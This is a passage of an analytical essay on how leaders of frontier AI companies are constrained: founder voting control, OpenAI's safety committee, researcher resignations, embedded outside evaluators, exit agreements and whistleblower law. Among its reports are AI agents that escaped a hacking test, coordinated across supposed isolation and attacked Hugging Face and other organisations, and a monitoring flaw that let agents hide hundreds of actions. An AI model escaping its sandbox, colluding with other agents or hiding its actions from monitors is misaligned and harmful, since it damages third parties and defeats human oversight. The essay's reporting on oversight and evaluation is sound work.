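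On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. On its face, this goes further than the revised policy because it makes no exception for competitors. But thezvi reads the registration statement as ruling out slowing the frontier alone, on the grounds that other companies would have to slow down too. Amodei can interpret his promise as he likes unless the board holds him to it.

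### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Other researchers who left OpenAI to start companies have adopted fewer visible limits on their leaders than Anthropic has. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. The announcement named no outside trustees and nobody who could overrule the founders. Sutskever had warned OpenAI's other founders about creating a dictator, and as an OpenAI director he had voted to dismiss Altman. He became Safe Superintelligence's chief executive when Gross left for Meta in 2025.

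Protecting a company from commercial pressure is different from limiting its leaders, though founders often present the two together. Investors who can't push for a quick release can't push for the chief executive's removal either. This protection works well if the founder is trustworthy, but it leaves outsiders few ways to restrain him if he isn't.

Murati started Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI. Press reports on its 2025 fundraising said that her vote on the board would outweigh all the other directors' votes combined, so they could not overrule her. The reports also said that the founding team held shares with extra votes and had agreed to let her cast them. Under those terms, she has a much stronger position than Amodei, who needs the support of three other founders to direct the Class F vote. Outside trustees also elect most of his company's board.

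Investors put about $2 billion into Thinking Machines in 2025 despite these reported terms, and experienced researchers joined it. Some of the researchers may have trusted Murati more than any board, and others may never have asked about the voting rules. Either way, those who left OpenAI to work for her did not use their scarcity to get a limit on her power.

One reason may be the OpenAI crisis, in which Murati and Sutskever saw a board use its power over a chief executive and lose within a week. A founder could conclude that boards need stronger powers, or that founders need enough votes to survive a hostile board. Anthropic partly adopted both measures.

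### Whether older companies copied Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that the company can start a "race to the top", in which it attracts staff and customers by adopting good practices and rivals then have to adopt them too. For limits on leaders, a clear success would be an older company giving outsiders some power over its executives to stop losing researchers to Anthropic.

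Published safety policies come closest to fitting the claim. OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy appeared, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, both list dangerous capabilities to test for and safeguards to match. But both are company policies and give no powers to outsiders. Governments were also asking for such policies. The British government asked AI companies to publish them before its November 2023 summit, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Anthropic probably influenced what the frameworks contained, but this does not show that rivals wrote them to keep their staff.

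In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. The pledge limits OpenAI's leaders only if the evaluators report to someone with power over those leaders. Altman may have made the pledge to reassure regulators or customers as much as researchers.

OpenAI's board resembles Anthropic's because a nonprofit has the power to appoint the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm. This similarity owes more to OpenAI's own history and to public officials than to competition for staff. The nonprofit was in charge before Anthropic existed, and its present powers come from an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general.

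Anthropic modeled its founders' voting control on a structure at the software company Palantir, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, which concentrated power in Elon Musk alone when it listed its shares in June. Sharing control among seven people is safer than giving it to one. But if Anthropic still recruits well after dropping its pause pledge and giving its founders 50.1% of the vote, a rival's chief executive could conclude that hiring Anthropic's researchers doesn't require copying the Trust.

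## Public resignations and what the companies changed afterwards

Twice since 2024, a leading AI company has strengthened its oversight soon after researchers resigned in public. OpenAI formed a safety committee in May 2024 and took its chief executive off it less than four months later. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The committee comes closer to limiting leaders than the evaluators do, and the resignations probably helped bring it about. The promises of access probably resulted more from a summer of security incidents and work the companies had already begun than from the resignations.

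### Who left OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Sutskever made no criticisms or demands, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it, but outsiders can only guess how much that dispute contributed to his departure.

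Leike was blunter in a series of posts on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Instead, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment that week and moved its remaining members to other teams. Fortune reported a few days later, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

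Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May, before she knew that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She said she shared their concerns and had others about OpenAI's decision-making, accountability, transparency and enforcement of its own policies. She also warned that technology companies can divide the people who challenge their power, and so weaken them. Of those who left OpenAI that year and publicly explained why, she came closest to objecting to its leaders' power, though she didn't call for any particular person or group to be able to overrule them.

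The widely repeated estimate that about half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had worked on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. He gave this count four months after he left, and it depends on whom he considered to be working on AGI rather than on the safety of current products. Even if he was right, about 14 departures over several months are not the same as a joint threat to leave. Kokotajlo thought that his colleagues had given up one by one.

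Miles Brundage left in October. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for AGI, and he thought that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier company, nor the world was ready. But he left mainly to publish more freely and to be independent of the industry, and he parted from OpenAI on good terms. The company dissolved his team too and spread its members among other groups. Within six months it had closed both of the teams whose main job was to think about AI more powerful than anything it had yet built. Many safety researchers still worked at OpenAI, but they had lost the senior colleagues best placed to argue with Altman, an effect of exit that worried Hirschman.

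### How the Safety and Security Committee changed

On 28 May 2024, 11 days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee. Four directors led it: board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other members were five senior technical staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of security (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and his employees therefore held six of the nine seats. The committee's first task was to review the company's safeguards within 90 days. It could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat.

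OpenAI's new safety committee was very poorly designed to restrain Altman, the company's chief executive. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as Altman taking charge of a new team with the same job as the one he had just dismantled. That is slightly unfair, because the dismantled team, Superalignment, did research, while the committee reviewed decisions. But the committee gave no reassurance to anyone who distrusted Altman.

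In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent body of the board. Its chair would be Zico Kolter, an AI safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University who had become a director the month before. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and all five technical staff were no longer listed as members.

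OpenAI has described the new committee's power over releases in two ways. In September 2024 it wrote that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In a document for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) gave that authority to the committee and didn't mention the rest of the board. If the committee can act alone, four outsiders can hold back a model Altman wants to sell, whereas if it needs the full board's agreement, he has a vote on the delay. Later, in October 2025, OpenAI made agreements with two state attorneys general that gave the committee's powers a firmer legal basis.

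Under the stronger reading, the committee limits Altman, but only narrowly. A delay affects what OpenAI sells, while people who fear a coup worry about what an executive might do with a model that is never sold. The committee also learns about a model's safety tests from the company's leadership. It meets regularly with the safety and security teams, which gives it another source if staff on those teams feel able to contradict their managers.

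OpenAI's board could already dismiss the chief executive, so it could presumably also tell him to delay a release. In September 2024, a small committee of directors took specific responsibility for using that power, and Altman left the committee. This makes a delay more likely, because four people who meet to discuss one model will notice more than a full board with many other things to discuss. But it does not protect the committee from the board, which created it and chose its members.

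### Why OpenAI changed the committee

Staff departures are a good explanation for the committee's creation. The timing fits, and much of the coverage linked the two. CNN's headline was *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt* (2024), and McKay, in *OpenAI Forms Safety and Security Committee*, also connected the committee to the loss of safety staff. Leike, a well-known researcher who had just left OpenAI, announced the same day as the committee's creation that he was joining a rival, Anthropic, to continue his work.

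OpenAI may have had other reasons to form the safety committee. It said in its announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. Its board had also promised new committees in March 2024, after an inquiry into Altman's dismissal, and may have planned one for safety all along. But a board that had planned carefully would probably not have given management most of the seats. The committee looks more like something OpenAI put together in a hurry because people were asking what it was doing about safety.

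The September change is harder to attribute to staff. OpenAI credited the committee's own 90-day review, but by then outsiders were also pressing the company. On 22 July five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI would keep its safety promises, including the 20% of computing power, and how it treated employees who raised concerns. In August California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill, so it had a reason to show that it could supervise itself. It was also raising billions of dollars from investors, who might have wanted better governance or just fewer bad headlines. Newsio's *OpenAI announces new independent board oversight committee focused on safety* (2024), a repost of a CNBC story, noted that the company had introduced the committee while dealing with controversy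 over its security.

The senators and the staff were not fully separate causes. Much of what the senators asked about had become public because former OpenAI employees talked about it. A resignation can therefore influence a company through a senator's letter, even if executives never worry about replacing the person who resigned. This influence depends on what the researcher knows and how much the public trusts her, not on how hard she is to replace, so safety researchers may have more influence this way than by threatening to leave.

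On this evidence, the departures probably led OpenAI to set up the committee sooner than it otherwise would have. Politicians and the press probably contributed at least as much as the departures to Altman's removal from it. Nobody who resigned had publicly asked for the committee or for his removal. Leike wanted resources, and OpenAI responded by setting up a committee that required very little computing power.

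### What people objected to in 2026

In February 2026 two researchers resigned within days of each other, and many outlets covered the resignations together. The headline of *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described both researchers as warning of risks, though their concerns were quite different.

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. In his resignation letter, published on 9 February, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, and for the company, to let their values govern what they did. He did not ask Anthropic to do anything in particular, and he planned to study poetry. Two weeks after the letter, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but he had not named that decision as his reason for leaving.

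Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in a New York Times essay that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that a business that earns money from advertising would be tempted to use this to manipulate them. She didn't oppose all advertising, and her suggested remedies included a binding structure with independent oversight of how the company uses personal data, and a trust with a legal duty to users. Her proposal, which concerned customer data, was the closest to a limit on leaders of any made in these resignations. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

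Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was closer to a capabilities researcher than a safety researcher. According to NDTV, he left before his equity vested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic had, but that they were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible, and he objected to the race and its speed.

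Two of his colleagues then publicly supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that people there really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

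Nolan thought this support set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. A company can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled or badly informed, but it can hardly say that about the people who run its safety research. The resignation is also a case of exit strengthening voice, since it gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak. However, they were confirming how dangerous the technology is, and neither threatened to leave or said that Amodei had too much power.

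David Robinson, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic in October. Both companies had promised to give evaluators access before then, so his essay can't have caused those promises.

Leike's objection could be met with more computing power, Hitzig's with rules on data, and Coxon's with slower development. A company could do all three and leave its chief executive as free as before to use its models for his own purposes. The people who resigned mostly wanted something other than limits on leaders, so their resignations are a poor test of whether researchers can win such limits. Most protesters at Google also wanted something else.

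### The summer's security incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI, investigated with OpenAI's permission. It reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

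Before Coxon resigned, both companies paused some of their training while they investigated. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had also signed a letter in July to ask for ways to slow down automated AI development. So by early September, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had several reasons to accept closer scrutiny, regardless of any resignations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
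| 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI hosts one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research in a pilot evaluation |
| 26 August | METR publishes its findings on the Hugging Face attack |
| 7 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators and Altman says OpenAI will match him |
| 29 September | Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies sign a White House accord that includes outside auditors |
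| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four groups of assessors |

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* five days after the resignation, but neither of the two reasons he gave for changing his mind was the resignation. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's computers.

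Coxon gave a similar account. He called METR's report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, and resigned days later. If the report alarmed both men, the essay would have followed the resignation even if Amodei had never read Coxon's post. This possible common cause is the main reason not to infer much from those five days.

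Some of the change had also started earlier. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ended almost four weeks before Coxon resigned. METR's *Featured Research* page lists several joint projects with Anthropic going back to October 2025, and by the spring of 2026 a METR staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents. After the essay, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The pilot makes his claim believable, although he would benefit from suggesting that he had already thought of pacing.

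Coxon's post may still have mattered. It spread far beyond the industry, and Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits it with bringing safety worries into the mainstream. An essay about slowing down had a much more sympathetic audience on 12 September than it would have had in August. Alberto also notes a more cynical reading, that Amodei was marketing Anthropic before its stock-market listing. Both explanations could be true. The resignation most plausibly brought the announcement forward or made the promise firmer. The public promise of continuous access went further than the occasional reviews METR had done before.

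### What METR can see at Anthropic

Amodei wanted the embedded evaluators to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and how it trains them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR had started this work (*An update on independent evaluators*). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures (the models' internal designs).

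The last exclusion is the most important for safety. Models have so far tended to write out their reasoning in readable form, and reading it is one of the main ways to notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning where people can't read it. METR could probably tell from the model's behaviour that something had changed, but it would find out late and struggle to explain why. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that designs could leak to competitors, which is a real danger because they would pay a great deal for them.

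Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic gives its other evaluators considerably worse terms. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, does narrower work and needs approval before it publishes.

The arrangement soon led to a public disagreement. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has an incentive to agree with it, so METR's public disagreement counts in its favour. METR also takes no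 payment for these reviews.

The same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust it on much of the reasoning, which is awkward when METR and Anthropic disagree.

None of this gives METR power over Amodei. The duties he listed don't include checking how executives use the company's unrestricted models. If METR found that he had ignored a threshold, it could publish the finding but would need the board, the trustees or a regulator to act on it.

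Others who work on evaluations saw this gap early. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at a policy institute and elsewhere, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating serious findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic could address part of this concern by letting METR contact the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust directly, and by requiring releases to wait while those directors consider a serious warning. A law would go further, and in November Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can end the arrangement, which it began voluntarily, though it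 would then look as though it had something to hide.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI has delivered less than the employee-level access that Altman promised. In November it agreed to a first phase with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in which each group examines particular questions. They get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports.

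In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September. If OpenAI was responding to the accord, the government deserves some of the credit that might otherwise go to Coxon or to competition with Anthropic.

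The terms also restrict what evaluators can repeat. Apollo may not publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. That is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which evaluators could not even disclose where OpenAI had made redactions. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood still found several weaknesses during the pilot, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

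Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. That autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, though the three deny leaking anything. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, evaluators could get every document they ask for and still miss problems that employees would otherwise have told them about.

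### Why "changed after" is not "changed because of"

Judging whether a resignation caused a change requires some idea of what the company would have done without it. Comparing companies helps only a little. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, yet OpenAI made nearly the same promise on the same day, which suggests that something other than losing an employee moved both companies, perhaps the incidents or the wish not to look less careful than a rival. But Coxon had also criticised OpenAI, so the comparison is imperfect.

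Amodei (2026) makes the most direct claim by any chief executive that researchers' choices of employer influence companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have cited a practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He gives no example, and he has an interest in the claim being true because it justifies Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which gives rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

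Even if Amodei is right in general, his account doesn't fit the evaluators well. Altman matched the promise before any candidate had time to turn OpenAI down over it. He might have acted because he expected candidates to turn OpenAI down, but only OpenAI's internal discussions could confirm that.

A few internal records would settle most of this. For Anthropic, the most useful would be dated drafts of Amodei's essay and the company's correspondence with METR. If a draft from August already contained the promise, Coxon's resignation didn't cause it. If the promise first appeared between 8 and 11 September, and messages from those days were about how many other researchers might follow him, there would be a strong case that he influenced it. Managers' notes on who threatened to leave that week would show whether executives risked losing more than one engineer.

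For OpenAI in 2024, the board's minutes should show who first proposed a safety committee and when. Drafts of the 90-day review would show when the idea of removing Altman from the committee came up. If the idea predates the senators' letter of 22 July, the letter can't have been its source. If it appeared only in August, it would help to know whether the directors were then discussing events in Washington or California, investors, or the latest departures.

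Companies have little reason to release such records, and executives may not write down that they gave in to pressure. Researchers can create some of the evidence themselves by telling the board in writing, before they resign, which rule would make them stay. Others can then compare that dated request with what the company does next.

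## Exit agreements, the 2024 right-to-warn letter and the freedom to speak

A public resignation puts little pressure on a company if the person resigning can't explain why. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice six days after the press first reported it. Protection for people who reveal what they know about dangerous AI has come much more slowly and still has large gaps.

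### How OpenAI kept former staff quiet

People who left OpenAI received a general release, a document in which they gave up legal claims against the company and agreed not to disparage it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who obtained a copy, as saying that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. OpenAI also threatened to take back vested equity, which was pay for work people had already done. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars.

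A separation letter quoted by the blogger Hasnain gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. But in two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. After one former employee refused the first version and got legal advice, OpenAI stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Because OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, he might have held valuable equity for years without being able to turn it into cash.

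The secrecy clause kept people who had signed from warning their colleagues. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the threat to equity had been in the exit papers since 2019. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an AI whistleblower support and advocacy group, dates the practice to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. In those years, a job applicant who asked former employees about OpenAI's leaders would have learned little, because she would have heard mostly praise or silence.

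### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He wrote about his concerns that month but didn't mention the agreement until 11 May, in a comment on LessWrong. The equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He still wasn't completely free to speak, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined.

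Vox published its first report on 17 May, and according to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents signed by senior executives, reportedly including Altman. This led Gizmodo and others to question his denial, though a signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that he and other executives answered questions about the agreement at a staff meeting on 22 May.

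OpenAI backed down on 23 May and told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce other non-disparagement terms, or terms that stopped people from recruiting former colleagues. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

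In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI can't reasonably cancel only the employee's promise on its own, but the exception may leave some important people bound by theirs. Senior staff with good lawyers are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms and to have watched the company's leaders closely.

OpenAI changed the policy only after Kokotajlo had revealed what refusing to sign might cost him, so his resignation alone didn't change it. OpenAI also lost very little by giving in. By Altman's account it had never carried out the threat, and parts of the agreement may not have been legally valid. Anyone who worked there might leave one day, so capabilities researchers and sales staff had the same financial reason to object as the safety team. A proposal to limit the chief executive wouldn't unite staff in this way, and might divide them. Bad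 publicity probably mattered too, because that week OpenAI was also dealing with the break-up of its Superalignment team and a complaint from the actress Scarlett Johansson about a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

Twelve days after the withdrawal, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised the letter, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

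All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. Seven months earlier, almost all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The organisers of the 2024 letter may never have sought hundreds of signatures. The four OpenAI employees did not threaten a walkout, and such a threat from four anonymous people would have carried little weight.

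The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate structures were not enough to change this. Employees could tell the public about the risks, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

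1. Never to ask for or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and never to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To let staff raise concerns about risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
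4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Once a proper anonymous route exists, staff would try that first.

The second promise comes closest to limiting leaders, because an employee could use it to reach the board without going through the chief executive. But none of the four promises would give the board any new power.

The newsletter Platformer headlined its article on the letter *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The question was fair, because the signatories described no particular incident, model or decision, and readers couldn't judge how bad things were at either company. The signatories had a good reason, since describing an incident might have broken the agreements they were complaining about. The letter is more precise about remedies, even legalistic, with much about agreements, vested benefits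 and intellectual property, and a company could meet a good part of it by rewriting a contract.

The fourth request is the hardest to defend. An employee would have to decide for herself that the other routes had failed and that the information was safe to publish. She could be wrong about either, and details of a model's dangerous abilities might help the people most likely to misuse them.

### What the companies have adopted since

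Companies have made the most progress on the first request, although much of that progress came before the letter. OpenAI had already withdrawn its agreements. Anthropic used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. When people raised this on LessWrong in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce existing agreements that contained them. That date is after OpenAI's withdrawal but before the letter, so the scandal at OpenAI explains Anthropic's change better than the letter does.

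Google did not respond to press questions about the letter. It dropped its lifelong ban on criticism from new DeepMind contracts only in the autumn of 2026, after Liguori's resignation. Meta and xAI had published no promise of this kind by January 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, last scored companies on whether their secrecy agreements clearly allow whistleblowing about safety. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. Google received its score months before the public learned of the lifelong ban. The score is compatible with the ban because a contract can let an employee report a danger to a regulator while forbidding her to criticise the company in a newspaper.

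OpenAI answered the letter's second request by pointing to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. In October 2024 it published its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. At the start of 2026 it was still the only large AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. AIWI found it unclear whether the people who handle reports are separate from OpenAI's lawyers, human resources staff and executives, which an employee would want to know before making a complaint about Altman.

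Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 already let staff report breaches of that policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. It also promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. This would let staff bypass one executive, but the process covers only breaches of one policy and does not include the outside organisation that the letter asked for.

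The third request is harder to check because it concerns a company's culture. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic after supporting Coxon in public. But Korbak's account of frightened colleagues at OpenAI suggests that the company has not met the request. None of the five companies is known to have accepted the fourth request.

### From the letter into law

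In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. The SEC already had a rule against contracts that stop people from reporting breaches of securities law to it. The complaint helped prompt the letter from five senators that month, but the SEC has not announced any action on it.

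California acted first. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice on regulating AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended clear protection for whistleblowers. Lessig reviewed a draft, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, was one of the group's three leaders. According to AIWI, the report also refers to the requests in the right-to-warn letter. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that includes whistleblower protection. The letter's signatories can claim only some of the credit, because SB 1047 had also contained whistleblower provisions.

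| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | Who can receive a report about an executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or an internal channel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal authorities, or people inside the company |
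| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) | Applied together since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | National authorities and the EU's AI Office, or an internal channel |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run the anonymous internal channel that the letter asked for, even if they had promised nothing. They must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom a report accuses. A complaint about a chief executive should therefore reach the rest of the board without going through that executive.

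But the law protects few people. An engineer who builds training systems might be the first to receive a suspicious order from the chief executive, yet SB 53's special protection may not cover her because safety isn't her job. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that reports of danger must also involve a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law's definition mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, AI that commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and AI that escapes control. A model that obeyed an executive's secret orders would fit none of these well. Staff could still report that the company had broken SB 53 itself, for example by misleading the public about its safety measures.

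The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people and more kinds of report. Staff would only need to reasonably believe that there was a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that an employee who had foreseen OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face and warned the government might not have had clear protection. The bill would probably have covered her. It would probably also cover a report that an executive was building a secret loyalty into a model sold to the armed forces, but it might not cover a report that an executive was using the company's AI to gain influence by legal means. People who suffered retaliation could go to court, could not be forced into arbitration, and could win double back pay.

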